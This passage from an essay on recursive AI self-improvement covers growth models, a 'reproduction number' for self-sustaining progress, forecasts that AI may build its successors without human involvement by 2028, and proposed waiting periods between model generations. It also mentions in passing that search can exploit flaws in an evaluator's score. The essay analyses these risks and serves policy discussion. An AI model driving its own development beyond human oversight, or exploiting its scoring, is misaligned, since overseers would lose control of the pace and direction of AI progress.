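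Even if progress has doubled in speed, the loop may not be self-sustaining. In the growth model, a one-off doubling of research effort speeds up progress at first, but the pace gradually returns to its earlier rate as ideas get harder to find. To sustain itself, the loop must keep accelerating progress without growth in staff or chips, and Anthropic has been adding both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction with a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when each improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates.

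The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated research to accelerate sharply. In an argument that Noahpinion quotes, he says AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years because computers could check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He estimates that an automated researcher, working ten times as fast as a person and around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work each week. The argument is a good one for writing and checking code, but a faster researcher doesn't shorten a training run, so the factor of 50 can't apply to the whole process.

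Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more in *Automating AI Research* (2026). An explosion would then follow by Good's argument, but the growth model also requires r to be above 1.

Dario Amodei thinks AI has already started to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. He wants companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

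In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors by itself. A company would have to wait before using a new model to help develop later ones. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

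By Ord's reasoning, a fixed wait would rule out infinite growth, because no round of the loop could take less time than the wait. It would have much less effect on the present pace. If new models appear every four months, 14 days adds at most 12% to each round, and earlier models can continue the research during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 84 days.

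### More computing or better choices

The history of search bears on what r might be when AI does the research. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that can use more computing power eventually outperform those that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those built to reason like chess masters, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended two such general methods, search and learning.

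Language models are good evidence for Sutton's argument. People spent decades designing better ways to mutate computer programs, but a general learning method applied to an enormous amount of text produced a better variation operator than any of theirs. However, more computing within a fixed search space has repeatedly reached a limit that only a change of representation could remove, as with Zoph and Le's controller and the uncertainty inequality.

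These findings conflict less than they seem to. A restrictive representation is a form of the built-in human knowledge Sutton warned against, and letting a language model write free-form code removes much of it. The evaluator is a harder problem because extra computing power doesn't determine what a search should look for, and it helps the search find flaws in the score as well as good designs. If automated research mostly improves what computers can easily check, AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term.

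The estimate of r comes from years when people did nearly all the research, including the invention of new representations. Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that AI effort adds to the stock of ideas in the same way as an equivalent amount of human effort. If AI systems mainly refine designs that people give them, they will run out of improvements sooner, and r will be lower for automated research than it was for human research. If they can also invent something as new as the Transformer was, r may be no lower. The companies could help settle this by publishing the share of their technical advances that came from AI, one of the figures Cunningham and colleagues request.
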